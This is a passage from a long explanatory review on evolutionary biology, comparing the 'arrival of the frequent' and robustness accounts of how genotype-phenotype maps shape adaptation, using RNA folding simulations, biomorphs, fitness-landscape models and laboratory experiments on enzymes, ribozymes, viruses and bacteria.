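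There is also a limit to how far fitness can make up for rarity. A copy of p1 has a 0.4% chance of taking over, and no copy of any shape can have a chance above 100%. A shape more than about 250 times as rare as p1 would therefore be less likely than p1 to take over, even if its fitness were infinite. The limit is lower if the frequent shape has a larger advantage. The difference in frequency between p1 and p2 is small compared with those in longer RNA, where local frequencies differ by many orders of magnitude.

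The formula for the odds predates Schaper and Louis's work. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, used a simple population model to answer the old argument that selection overwhelms differences in mutation. They showed that when some variants arise more often than others, this bias can strongly influence the outcome even if mutation rates are tiny compared with the selective advantages.

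*Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) describes a model with one starting type, two possible improvements and no neutral networks. One improvement has twice the advantage of the other (0.02 against 0.01), but mutation produces the weaker one up to a thousand times as often. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the odds in favour of the weaker improvement were close to the mutation bias divided by two, as the formula predicts. Scaling both advantages over a 200-fold range, with their ratio fixed, did not change the odds. This is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of mutation and selection as opposing forces, in which stronger selection should favour the fitter improvement more often.

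Schaper and Louis add a new source of bias, the map from genotypes to phenotypes. Even if every mutation is equally likely, this map can make one phenotype arise millions of times as often as another. They also include neutral drift, which makes the race between phenotypes more lopsided than the formula suggests.

### Bursts of the same mutant

The formula for the odds assumes that copies of p1 and p2 arrive at steady average rates. But a uniform population can produce a new phenotype only while its genotype has a neighbour with that phenotype. *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* (Martin, Schaper and colleagues, 2024) calls such a genotype a portal. The population produces the phenotype repeatedly while it is on a portal, so copies arrive in bursts.

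In one simulation, researchers counted how often a particular RNA shape appeared in each stretch of 3,000 generations. If copies had arrived independently at a constant rate, about two thirds of the counts would have been within one standard deviation of the average, but only 0.18% were. The count was below that range in 73% of the stretches and above it in 27%.

A burst gives a phenotype many attempts at fixation in quick succession. If each copy has a probability P of taking over and a burst contains M copies, then the probability that one of them succeeds before the population moves on is approximately

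P_burst = 1 / (1 + 1/(P × M))

The probability that a phenotype takes over during its first burst is close to 1 once P × M is well above 1, so extra fitness hardly matters. The outcome then depends on which kind of portal the population reaches first.

Schaper found that about 77% of the strands in the starting network are portals to p1, meaning that they have a neighbour with that shape, and only about 4% are portals to p2. Suppose p2 has 45 times the advantage of p1, which should give the two shapes even odds. A portal to p1 has on average about three neighbours with that shape, so a burst contains some 230 copies and succeeds about half the time. A burst of p2 has about 90 copies and succeeds more than 90% of the time. The 45-fold advantage therefore only about doubles a burst's chance of success, while portals to p1 are more than 17 times as common. By this rough estimate, p1 is still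 favoured by about nine to one when mutations are rare. Schaper's simulations agree with the direction of this result. The steady-rate formula gave reasonable predictions only at low mutation rates and when both shapes were equally fit.

Martin and colleagues measured the same effect on the time a single beneficial shape takes to reach fixation. When they raised its advantage about a hundredfold, the average time fell by a factor of 62 in a model with steady arrivals, but by a factor of only 2.6 on the RNA map. They also ran the simulations on simplified maps to find out which features of RNA cause the bursts. Even a map with randomly placed phenotypes produced bursts, because any genotype has a limited number of neighbours. Restoring the real pattern of neutral links changed little, but restoring the tendency of portals to lie close together made the bursts considerably stronger.

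Bursts fade in populations with many different genotypes and in populations with fewer members than the genotype has letters. Martin and colleagues estimate that vertebrate genes of up to about a thousand letters meet the conditions for bursts. Most microbes probably do not, because their populations are too large. This makes bursts harder to study, since evolution experiments usually use microbes. Nobody has yet observed bursts directly, which would require recording the genotype and phenotype of every new mutant, including those that vanish immediately.

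### Survival of the flattest and free fitness

Two other effects favour phenotypes with large neutral sets. One is survival of the flattest, which Claus Wilke and colleagues described in 2001 in experiments with digital organisms. At high mutation rates, a very fit phenotype can lose to a less fit but more robust one if too many of its offspring are defective mutants. The name refers to fitness landscapes, in which a robust phenotype is a broad plateau and a fragile one is a narrow peak.

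This effect also appears in the race, since p1 has a robustness of 0.41 and p2 only 0.20. The fraction of a strand's offspring that lose their shape is roughly L × μ × (1 − ρ). At μ = 0.001 this fraction differs little between p1 and p2, but p2 already needs more than twice the advantage of p1 to grow as fast. At μ = 0.01 it needs about 15 times as much. In Schaper's simulations at high mutation rates, most populations discovered p2 but failed to keep it unless its advantage was very large. For moderate advantages, p2 did best at an intermediate mutation rate, where populations found it fairly often and could still keep it.

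Yoh Iwasa introduced free fitness in 1988, modelling it on free energy in physics. It is the sum of a phenotype's fitness and a term similar to entropy, which reflects how many genotypes produce that phenotype. In the long run, a population is most likely to have a phenotype with high free fitness, so a phenotype that many genotypes produce can be more likely than a somewhat fitter one. The theory applies to a population that has had time to switch between the alternatives many times.

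Both effects assume something close to equilibrium, either between mutation and selection or between visits to different phenotypes. The arrival of the frequent needs no such balance, since p1 can win before p2 first appears. Lowering the mutation rate removes survival of the flattest but strengthens the bias in arrival. Starting with many copies of both phenotypes removes the bias in arrival, but a fragile phenotype would still lose at high mutation rates.

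Schaper and Louis acknowledge that their race is a borderline case, because at high mutation rates populations regularly find p2 and free fitness could then describe the results. The 20-letter strands better support the stronger claim that some of the fittest phenotypes never arrive, since thousands of accessible shapes failed to appear in 2 billion generations. The three effects would be hard to distinguish by surveying the traits organisms have today, because all three favour common phenotypes.

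### Biomorphs

The bias in RNA folding could in principle be peculiar to molecules. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, looked for it in biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins invented for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Dawkins bred them on a computer by picking the offspring he liked, to show what selection can achieve in small steps.

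A biomorph's genotype consists of nine whole numbers. The first eight set the directions and lengths of its lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. A mutation raises or lowers one number by one. Martin, Camargo and Louis drew the figures for all 46 million genotypes within a fixed range and counted two figures as the same phenotype if they looked identical on a grid of 30 by 30 pixels. This left about 9.8 million phenotypes. Some have more than 100,000 genotypes, while about 9 million have only two. The common figures are simple, partly because a figure that stops branching early doesn't use some of its genes, so those genes can take any value.

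The race started from a figure whose mutations lead to one fitter figure with a probability of 0.0097 and to another, fitter still, with a probability of 0.00019. All other figures were lethal. With 500 individuals and μ = 0.0001, the first appears about once every 230 generations and the second about once every 12,000. In a thousand runs for each combination of advantages, the rarer figure seldom appeared before the first fixation, so it seldom won. Its chance of appearing rose slightly when the common figure had only a small advantage and took longer to spread. The rarer figure was likely to take over once it appeared, so, unlike in the race at μ = 0.001, it usually lost because it had not appeared in time.

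These results show that phenotype bias can arise from a growth process as well as from folding, but the bias depends heavily on the starting figure. Single mutations from another starting figure could not reach 99.997% of all biomorphs, even though that figure had more accessible phenotypes than most. A figure with two genotypes has at most 36 mutations between them, and these usually lead to ten or more different phenotypes, so none of the phenotypes can be much more likely than the rest. Most of the elaborate figures in Dawkins's book probably have very small neutral sets. Selection between such figures would therefore have little or no bias to overcome.

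Another result of the study favours the robustness account. Dawkins once lost the genotype of an insect-like figure and struggled to breed it again. Martin, Camargo and Louis traced a path of 13 mutations from a single dot to a similar beetle-like figure. If every mutation changes the figure, selection has to favour a long series of intermediate forms. By allowing neutral mutations in between, they found a path with far fewer changes of form, which makes it easier to imagine fitness rising with each change.

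### When the fitter trait wins

Selection again determines the outcome when the fitter variant is already present. In Stoltzfus's simulations, even a thousandfold mutation bias had essentially no effect when each improvement started in just 0.5% of the population. A twofold advantage only doubles a new variant's chance of surviving while it is rare, but once both variants are established, the fitter one almost always displaces the other.

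A high supply of new mutations has much the same result, because it keeps many variants in the population. On Schaper and Louis's random map, a population that produced 120 mutants per generation found every phenotype with a φ_pq above about 1/120 within a generation or two. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews simulations of protein evolution that measure the influence of mutation bias on a scale from 0 to 1. The influence is close to 1 when the population size times the mutation rate is about 0.0001, and most of its decline towards 0 happens as this product rises from 0.01 to 1. Even in a large population, however, a phenotype with a low enough φ_pq will be missing and so cannot compete with the others.

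The population will also probably discover p if the environment stays the same for much longer than T_p. If p is the only improvement available, it will eventually take over. With a competitor like p1, a long wait may not be enough, because strong selection makes the step back from p1 to q very unlikely. If single mutations led from p1 to p2, the population could still reach the fitter p2 after p1 had taken over.

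The last condition is that the bias must be small compared with the difference in fitness. A phenotype that arises three times as often as its rival will usually lose if the rival has ten times its fitness advantage, at least when arrivals are steady. But if it arises a million times as often, no fitness advantage is large enough for the rival to win.

All these comparisons involve one frequent and one rare phenotype, but a new environment might favour any of a great many rare ones. The chance of finding a favoured phenotype then depends on how often mutation produces any member of that group. In the RNA simulations, it rarely does. According to the discovery formula, only about one in a thousand mutations produces any of the roughly 3,700 accessible shapes that never appeared. Among biomorphs, however, almost 40% of all genotypes produce figures that have only two genotypes each, so a randomly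 drawn genotype has a good chance of producing one of these figures, even though any particular one is extremely unlikely to appear.

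## Complete maps of small systems put both accounts to the test

Each race in the previous section began on a neutral network chosen by the researchers, with one or two fitter phenotypes next to it, and a different choice could have changed which phenotype won. With a complete genotype-phenotype map, researchers can start populations on common and rare phenotypes, give them common and rare targets, and check whether a population that failed had any route to its target.

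### More neighbours, less variety

For *The Ascent of the Abundant*, Matthew Cowperthwaite and colleagues folded every RNA strand of each length from 12 to 18 letters. The number of shapes roughly doubles with each extra letter, from 59 at 12 letters to 3,211 at 18. They linked two shapes if a single mutation can change one into the other, and counted each shape's links. Abundant shapes, those with many genotypes, border on more shapes than rare ones do, with a correlation of 0.88 for 12 letters and 0.91 for 18. This confirms Wagner's claim that large neutral sets border on more phenotypes. His own correlation for phenotypes relied on an estimate that had frequency built into it, whereas these counts come directly from the map. A population confined to one part of a neutral set loses little of this advantage. In the 12-letter map, each large connected network typically borders on more than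 three quarters of the shapes around the whole set.

A count of neighbours leaves out how often mutations lead to each of them. Cowperthwaite and colleagues therefore also calculated f_ij, the share of the mutations leaving shape i that produce shape j. (Neutral mutations do not leave the shape, so they don't count.) From these shares they derived a measure of diversity adapted from ecology, the probability that two randomly chosen mutations out of a neutral set produce different shapes:

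diversity around i = 1 − Σ_j f_ij²

In the 12-letter map, diversity falls as abundance rises, though abundance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. A clearer pattern is that mutations from abundant shapes lead mostly to other abundant shapes.

By one measure, then, abundant shapes have richer surroundings than rare ones, and by the other they have poorer ones. An invented example with two networks shows how both can be true:

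| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations that leave the network | 1,000 | 30 |
| Where they lead | 951 to one phenotype, 1 to each of 49 others | 3 to each of 10 phenotypes |
| Number of neighbouring phenotypes | 50 | 10 |
| Diversity | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The diversity is 1 − (0.951² + 49 × 0.001²), or about 0.10, for network A and 1 − 10 × 0.1², or 0.90, for network B. Mutations to A produce more distinct phenotypes than mutations to B (50 versus 10), but A's diversity is lower because nearly all its mutations produce the same phenotype.

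The two measures apply to different lengths of time. Suppose that a population on each network produces these mutations at random. After 30 mutations, the population on B has produced on average 9.6 of its 10 neighbouring phenotypes, and the population on A only 2.4 of its 50. The population on A catches up after about 200 mutations and has produced more from then on. Which network offers more new phenotypes therefore depends on how many mutants a population can produce before the environment changes or a rival takes over.

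Wagner's simulated populations fit this reading. He counted the shapes that one further mutation could produce, whether or not any strand underwent that mutation, so his populations on the common shape scored higher in the same way as A. Both results can be right about RNA. The frequency account concerns which phenotypes appear first, so it requires the diversity measure or something similar.

### Searches for a chosen shape

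Cowperthwaite and colleagues simulated populations of a thousand 12-letter strands to find out which measure matters for adaptation. They chose ten founding shapes and twelve target shapes, each group ranging from common to rare, and started from 20 different strands for each founding shape, which gave 2,400 runs of up to a million generations. A strand's fitness depended on how closely its shape matched the target, position by position. Fitness ranged from about 1 to 100, and the target was more than 17 times as fit as any other shape.

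A run counted as a success if the target ever appeared. The success rate rose with the abundance of the target (r = 0.76) and had no detectable relationship with the abundance of the founding shape (r = −0.02). Failed populations consisted mostly of shapes more abundant than the target. Survival of the flattest cannot explain these failures, because it requires the fitter shape to appear and then lose, and the target never appeared in these runs despite its enormous fitness advantage.

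The complete map also shows that some series of neutral and beneficial mutations led from every starting point to the target, so the failures were not due to a missing route. The populations produced too few mutants. At 0.3 mutants per generation, a population produces about 300,000 in a million generations. If each target turned up in proportion to its phenotype frequency, the most common one would appear about 3,900 times in a run and the rarest about twice. Since a nearly uniform population keeps producing the same few mutants, many runs would never produce the rarest target.

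Populations took about 339,000 generations on average to reach the target, and this time did not depend significantly on the target's abundance. That seems to count against the frequency account, but the comparison includes only runs that reached the target. The slowest searches for rare shapes probably failed, so they lowered the success rate and were left out of the arrival times.

Wagner's 2008 paper on robustness and evolvability reports a similar test with a similar outcome. Wagner drew random pairs of shapes of 30-letter strands and had a single strand walk from the first shape to the second. At each step he changed one random letter and kept the change unless it took the strand further from the target. Over about 37,000 such walks, walk length barely correlated with the robustness of the starting strand (0.01) or the frequency of its shape (0.006). The difference between the two shapes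 also had little effect. Only the frequency of the target had a moderate effect, with rarer targets taking longer to reach (a correlation of −0.21, or −0.34 when he averaged the walks from each starting shape).

The start hardly matters, probably because the walks passed through a median of 63 other shapes, and by then the first shape's properties had lost their influence. However, the starting shape's robustness did not help even in walks that crossed fewer than ten shapes. Wagner concludes that this kind of evolvability, the ease of finding a preset target, is independent of robustness. The robustness account is thus well supported when it predicts how many phenotypes a population can reach, but less so when it predicts whether the population will find a particular one.

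Cowperthwaite and colleagues go further and argue that large neutral networks are more likely to impede evolution than to help it. Their simulations do not support this for the founding shape, because an impediment should have produced a clearly negative correlation. They also note that populations spent more total time on abundant shapes (r = 0.75), but those shapes arose far more often, so the correlation does not show how hard they were to leave. Neither study removed the neutral networks from the map to see how populations would evolve without them.

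### Why neighbours resemble each other

Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, compared three computed maps with random versions that keep each phenotype's frequency but reassign its genotypes at random. The maps were RNA folding, a simplified model of protein folding, and a model in which square tiles stick together into clusters, much as folded proteins do.

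In a random map, the robustness of a phenotype equals its frequency. In the three computed maps, robustness is much higher than this and grows roughly with the logarithm of frequency. Genotypes with the same phenotype also cluster beyond immediate neighbours. In 12-letter RNA, a strand with up to six mutations is still more likely than a random strand to have the original shape.

Greenbury and colleagues explain the clustering with a word game that John Maynard Smith used in 1970. Each step changes one letter and must leave a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 4,175 (0.9%) are valid Scrabble words. Each string has 100 neighbours, so if valid words were scattered at random, a word would have slightly less than one valid neighbour on average. It has about 11 because English words follow patterns. For example, 74% of four-letter words have a vowel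 in second place, and changing a different letter leaves that vowel intact. The physics of folding has a comparable effect on RNA and proteins. Most robustness therefore needs no explanation by natural selection, although selection may still favour the more robust genotypes within a network.

The clustering matters because large neutral networks form only if a genotype has, on average, at least about one neutral neighbour. For a sequence of L letters from an alphabet of K, this requires a robustness of about

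1 / ((K − 1) × L)

or 0.006 for RNA strands of 55 letters. At that length there are about 8 × 10^12 shapes with an average frequency of about 10^−13, and not one of them is frequent enough to reach the threshold by chance. The estimated average robustness is 0.14, about 12 orders of magnitude above the random expectation.

Most phenotypes in Wei and Zhang's shuffled map bordered on more phenotypes than in the unshuffled map, but a population can use only the borders it can reach. In a shuffled map of 55-letter RNA, nearly every strand would be cut off from all others with its shape. A population there could reach only 165 neighbours and would be stuck unless one of them was fitter. Greenbury and colleagues, who include Louis and Schaper, suggest that evolution as we know it might be impossible if strands with the same shape were not clustered together. The proponents of the frequency account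 agree with Wagner on this point.

The same resemblance between neighbours also slows the search for new phenotypes. A strand that has one neighbour with a given shape tends to have several, so fewer strands have any. For two of the most common 20-letter shapes, only 12% of the strands with one shape have a neighbour with the other, compared with the 20% expected from the average mutation probability. Two strands linked by a neutral mutation also tend to have neighbours with similar shapes, so each neutral step uncovers fewer new ones. On the neutral network of a 76-letter transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins, a neutral step uncovers about 20 new shapes, although every strand has 228 neighbours. A third effect helps the search, because strands that fold have fewer unfolded neighbours than expected by chance, which leaves more mutations that might be useful.

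When Greenbury and colleagues averaged over a whole neutral set, these local effects mostly cancelled out for phenotypes other than the set's own. Local frequency followed global frequency closely in the tile map, as it does in RNA, and somewhat less closely in the protein map, except for phenotypes that no single mutation could reach. The computed maps therefore connect genotypes with the same phenotype in a way that is far from random, as the robustness account requires, but mutations lead to each of the other phenotypes at nearly random rates, as the frequency account assumes.

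### Peaks and the ways around them

The geneticist Sewall Wright worried in 1932 that populations would get stuck on minor peaks of the fitness landscape, where every available mutation lowers fitness. Neutral networks might offer a way around such peaks. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 test of this idea by Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert on three biologically realistic maps. They assigned random fitness values to the phenotypes and made a randomly chosen target the fittest. They then measured navigability, the average probability that some path of neutral and beneficial mutations leads from one phenotype to the target. Such paths usually existed, even though the fitness values were random.

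Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out which property of a map is responsible. They treat each connected neutral network as a single point, called a neutral component. Its evolvability, ε, is the number of different phenotypes that single mutations from it can produce. The component is a peak if its own phenotype is fitter than all ε of these. With random fitness values, each of the ε + 1 phenotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so

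probability of being a peak = 1 / (ε + 1)

By this formula, network A in the example has a 1/51 chance of being a peak, or about 2%, and network B has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%. The formula does not include a component's size or robustness, which make a peak less likely only because large, robust components tend to border on more phenotypes. Size does affect how much of the map consists of peaks. All four computed maps of protein folding have many peaks, but most are tiny, so few genotypes belong to one. Across nine maps, the formula closely predicted the average number of peaks in simulations.

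Two of the nine maps form a controlled test of Wagner's argument that neighboring phenotypes have to vary along a neutral network. In the Fibonacci map, a genotype is a string of twelve digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The phenotype consists of the digits before the first 2, so a string beginning 012 has phenotype 01. The digits after that 2 have no effect unless it mutates. If it does, the phenotype extends to the next 2 and includes some of those digits, so earlier neutral changes to them alter what the mutation produces. Across its whole network, phenotype 01 borders more than a thousand others. In the second version, the first 2 cannot mutate and no new 2 can arise before it. The neutral networks stay the same size, but phenotype 01 now borders only two others, 00 and 11, and its chance of being a peak rises from under one in a thousand to one in three. Srivastava and colleagues found that landscapes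 built on this second map were much more rugged, as Wagner's argument would suggest.

These calculations also support the robustness account because the peaks that remain on large networks tend to be high. A component with many neighbours is a peak only if it is fitter than all of them. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a peak with ε neighbours has an expected fitness of (ε + 1)/(ε + 2), or about 0.92 for B and 0.98 for A.

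### Paths that exist and paths that populations take

A simple count of neighbours is the right measure of whether a path exists, because a single beneficial mutation is enough, however rare it is. But a population still has to find that mutation. In 48% of all random fitness assignments, network A is not a peak, but its one dominant neighbour is less fit. Each fitter neighbour then accounts for only one in a thousand of the mutations out of A. If there is only one fitter neighbour, the population needs on average a thousand mutations out of A to find it. If A also has a robustness of 90%, nine out of ten mutations are neutral, so the population needs on average ten thousand mutations in all.

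A neutral network that holds a population for a very long time in this way is an entropic trap. The population can move, but nearly all its moves keep it on the network. The review by Srivastava and colleagues describes such traps in biomorphs, the branching stick figures from Dawkins's book. Their landscape had high navigability when fitness depended on similarity to the target, but very few simulated populations reached the target. On average, 32% of the walks were still on neutral plateaus at the limit of a million steps, and 68% ended on local peaks. The bias towards simple figures may be one cause. Another may be that a biomorph's genes can change by only one unit at a time, which gives each genotype few neighbours.

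Large plateaus did trap populations, but local peaks stopped about twice as many. The phenotype bias behind the arrival of the frequent may have steered some of those populations towards the wrong peak, though the percentages alone cannot show it. Plateaus are also less permanent obstacles than peaks, since a population that keeps producing mutants on a plateau will eventually leave it. By contrast, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert found that populations evolving between functional RNA sequences were likely to use the paths that existed. Whether populations follow existing paths evidently depends on the map and on how fitness is assigned to it.

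Adding paths can even lower the chance of success. In a family of artificial landscapes, allowing more letters at each position created more uphill paths to the highest peak, but the share of all uphill paths that ended there went down. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose rating landscapes by where populations end up:

navigational ruggedness = 1 − Σ (probability of reaching a peak × its relative fitness)

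The sum runs over all peaks, with the fitness of the highest peak set to 1. A landscape with thousands of low peaks can score well if populations rarely end on them.

In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) directly measured how often mutational walks reach the fittest phenotype. An alphabet of four letters allows ten essentially different rules for which letters can pair, and natural RNA uses one of them. For each rule, they computed a complete map of 12-letter strands, using a simplified folding method that reproduced the main features of the standard map. They placed 200 random fitness landscapes on every map and ran a thousand walks on each landscape. Under the natural rule, more than 80% of the walks reached the fittest phenotype within a thousand mutational steps, and only two other rules did as well.

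Within every map, walks succeeded more often when the fittest phenotype was a frequent one, as the frequency account predicts. But frequency could not explain why walks succeeded more often in some maps than in others, since the fittest phenotype had on average about the same share of genotypes in nine of the ten. When the fittest phenotype was equally frequent, about 60% of walks succeeded under the natural rule and only about 10% under one of the worst rules. The maps differed in how many phenotypes an average neutral network borders on. The number is more than 22 in most of the maps, but only 10 to 14 under the two rules with the most local peaks. By the formula of Srivastava and colleagues, networks with so few neighbouring phenotypes are more likely to be peaks, where walks get stuck.

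These walks therefore show a role for both accounts. The target's frequency affects the odds of success within a map, and the variety around the map's networks affects how well populations do on the map as a whole. The high success rates may not extend to longer molecules, because none of the ten maps has more than 47 shapes, far fewer than the thousands that Schaper and Louis's populations of 20-letter strands failed to find.

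## Laboratory evolution and traits found in nature

Nobody can list every genotype of a real enzyme or virus, so when a trait fails to evolve in the laboratory, experimenters usually cannot tell whether any mutational path led to it. They can, however, change one property of the starting point, let populations evolve and compare the results. They test the robustness account by starting from more and less robust molecules or viruses, and the logic of the frequency account by altering how often a particular mutation arises.

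### Proteins with stability to spare

A protein must fold into its proper structure to work, and most mutations make that structure a little less stable. Selection does not favor more stability than a protein needs to function, so most natural proteins have little to spare. Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues (2006), in *Protein stability promotes evolvability*, tested whether extra stability makes new functions easier to evolve. They compared two variants of a bacterial enzyme, cytochrome P450 BM3, that differ at 8 of 464 amino acids and work equally well. Ten minutes of heating ruins half of a sample of the less stable variant at 47 °C and half of a sample of the more stable one at 62 °C. The researchers copied both genes with the same error rate, about 4.5 mutations per gene, and tested the mutants on five substances that the original enzymes processed weakly or not at all.

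Mutants of the stable enzyme were more likely to fold properly than mutants of the less stable one (61% against 33%). In 8,160 tests for each enzyme, the stable one also produced more mutants with new or clearly improved activity, 13 against 4. These numbers are small, and if both enzymes had the same chance of success, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about one experiment in 20. In a computer model of much simpler proteins, where the researchers could also control stability, the corresponding counts were 56 and 15.

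One mutation illustrates the cause. It replaced an amino acid in the pocket where the enzyme holds its target, which allowed the stable variant to process naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug, but lowered its heat tolerance by 8 °C. When Bloom and colleagues made the same replacement in the less stable variant, they recovered only misfolded, inactive protein.

Wagner proposed a different mechanism. In his RNA samples, a single robust genotype has fewer new phenotypes around it, and a population makes up for this by drifting. The stable P450 has more new functions around it even without drift. The two cases differ because Wagner counted every other RNA shape as a new phenotype, whereas an enzyme that loses its structure usually has no function to count. Extra stability turns some of these nonfunctional neighbours into working ones.

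Extra stability does not always help a protein evolve new functions. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* examines the protein with which the virus λ recognizes the bacteria it infects. On average, stabilizing this protein reduced its capacity to evolve the use of an additional entry point, and later destabilizing mutations restored that capacity. This is surprising because the mutations that let λ use the additional entry point also destabilize the protein, so extra stability should have made them easier to tolerate.

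The history of the P450 family is closer to Bloom and colleagues' result. According to *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes*, the ancestors of one group of these enzymes tolerated heat well and processed many foreign chemicals slowly. Their descendants, including about ten enzymes in humans, became more active on different subsets of those chemicals. This pattern is expected under the robustness account, but the order of events alone does not prove that stability caused the diversity. A related group of P450 enzymes shows little such change between its ancestor and the main human form.

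Bloom and colleagues started from an enzyme that earlier researchers had selected for heat tolerance. Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020), in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, asked whether ordinary selection for a protein's existing function can produce robustness too. They put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into bacteria and ran four rounds of mutation and selection. In four populations only the brightest fifth of the cells survived, in another four every cell that glowed above background survived, and in the last four there was no selection. All twelve populations then went through four rounds of identical selection for green light.

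The strongly selected populations turned green fastest, even though they began the second phase with less genetic diversity than the weakly selected ones and the two mutations that shift the colour were no more common in them. But their proteins had become more robust. When the researchers added another dose of random mutations, the share of cells that glowed a brighter green than the original was 3.8 times as high in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 326 times as high as in the unselected ones. The strongly selected populations had picked up mutations that help the protein fold, and Zheng and colleagues estimate that more than 75% of the benefit of these mutations came from robustness rather than a direct gain in brightness.

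In the theory, robustness and genetic diversity usually go together. In this experiment, strong selection raised robustness, while weak selection preserved more diversity. Robustness mattered more. Much of the extra diversity under weak selection consisted of slightly harmful mutations, which slowed the spread of useful ones.

The experiment measured how fast a new trait spreads. It could hardly have shown which trait appears first, because the researchers selected only for green light and the same two mutations swept through all 12 populations, regardless of their history.

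### Drifting before the environment changes

Wagner's mechanism requires a population to accumulate neutral mutations that turn out to be useful later. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, created such a population in the test tube. They started with a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme, in this case by cutting and joining other RNA strands. For ten generations they mutated two lines of this ribozyme and kept only the molecules that could still perform this reaction. By then fewer than 1% of the molecules had the original sequence, but the activity of the two lines had not changed significantly.

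The researchers then replaced the ribozyme's target with a chemically altered one that it processed poorly. They gave this target to both drifted lines and to a third line that had not drifted, each containing about 10^13 molecules. Over five generations, activity rose about eight times as fast in one drifted line as in the line without drift, and about six times as fast in the other drifted line.

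Sequencing showed that a combination of four mutations explained much of the difference. Together, they more than doubled the speed of the reaction with the new target. None of the four significantly improved the old reaction, and one made it worse. After the ten generations of drift, many molecules in the second drifted line already had two or three of these mutations, while in the line without drift, hardly any had two at the start and none had three. Eight generations later, the full combination made up 23% of the second drifted line but only 0.2% of the line without drift.

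This is good evidence that drift can carry a population closer to genotypes that only later become useful. It is weaker evidence of how much drift helps, because the experiment had only one line without drift. The experiment also did not vary robustness, since all the lines came from the same ribozyme.

The drifted lines also differed in which genotype led. In the first, the genotype that spread fastest had several deleted letters and worked only when mixed with other ribozymes. The four-mutation combination was also present in that line but reached only 8%. Drift sped up adaptation in both lines, but the starting network was the same size for both, so its size could not have predicted which genotype would lead.

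### Two mutations in a virus

McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, varied robustness in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses enter the same cell, the working proteins of one can make up for the defects of another, so selection on each virus to withstand mutations by itself is weaker. Viruses that had evolved for 300 generations with frequent shared infections had therefore become less robust ("brittle") than viruses that had usually infected cells alone.

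McBride and colleagues started 12 populations from robust viruses and 12 from brittle ones. Every fifth generation they heated the viruses to 45 °C for five minutes, which prevents about 80% of ordinary φ6 particles from reproducing. The two groups began with similar survival rates, 14.9% and 13.5%. After 50 generations, survival had improved significantly more in the populations with robust founders.

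The comparison has two weaknesses. In the full collection of 60 viruses from which these 24 came, random mutations reduced fitness more in the brittle viruses. Among the 24, the average loss of fitness was still about three times as large in the brittle group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 24 founders also came from only six populations, three of each kind, so some other difference between those populations could have contributed to the result.

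Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, repeated the heat treatment with the six whole populations and sequenced them afterwards. After six days, all three robust populations had become more heat-tolerant, while the brittle ones had barely changed. The most useful mutation changed a G to a T in the gene for the protein the virus uses to break through the bacterial cell wall. After ten days, this mutation had taken over two of the robust populations and was present in about half of the viruses in the third. It had also taken over one brittle population, which had caught up with the robust ones. The mutation was rare in another brittle population and absent from the last, but those two shared a different mutation in the same gene, from A to G, which seems to give less protection.

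Populations with different histories thus evolved different solutions, and the robust ones were more likely to evolve the better one. With three populations on each side, this is only suggestive. Changes between A and G or between C and T, called transitions, usually happen more often than all other changes between letters, called transversions. The lesser mutation is a transition and the better one a transversion. On the frequency account, unequal mutation rates might therefore help explain why two brittle populations acquired the lesser mutation, though not why the robust populations didn't. Settling this would require measuring how often each mutation arises in each kind of virus.

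The benefit of robustness is not general among viruses either. Cuevas, Moya and Sanjuán found no such benefit in an experiment on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Goldhill and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that it may have missed the effect because it started from single viruses, which have had no chance to spread over a neutral network. But McBride and colleagues also started from single viruses and did find an effect.

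### Mutations that arise at unequal rates

In the simulations of Schaper and Louis, every mutation was equally likely, and some phenotypes arose more often because more mutations led to them. In real organisms, mutation rates differ as well. For a population of N individuals that all have genotype g, the number of mutants with phenotype p per generation is

m_p = N × Σ μ(g → g′)

The sum runs over all neighbours g′ with phenotype p, and μ(g → g′) is the mutation rate from g to g′. Phenotype bias adds terms to this sum, while a bias in mutation rates makes some terms larger. Selection acts only on the mutants that appear, so it works the same way in both cases. Experiments with mutation rates can therefore test whether phenotypes that arise more often prevail, but not whether genotype-phenotype maps in nature are uneven enough to affect which phenotypes evolve.

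*A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built* (Horton, Flanagan and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest such experiment. It used two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could not swim because they lacked the gene that switches on their flagella. On soft agar, a mutant that regains the ability to swim spreads outward and reaches fresh food. In 23 of 24 populations of one strain, the first swimmers had the same mutation, from A to C at position 289 of the gene *ntrB*. The other strain regained swimming through various mutations in several genes.

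The ntrB mutation at position 289 probably recurred because it nearly always appeared first, rather than because it produced the best swimmers. When Horton and colleagues placed it in direct competition with two other ntrB mutations, it led at the edge of the colony in 4 of 15 trials, against 8 and 3 for its competitors. If it started only three hours late, it never led.

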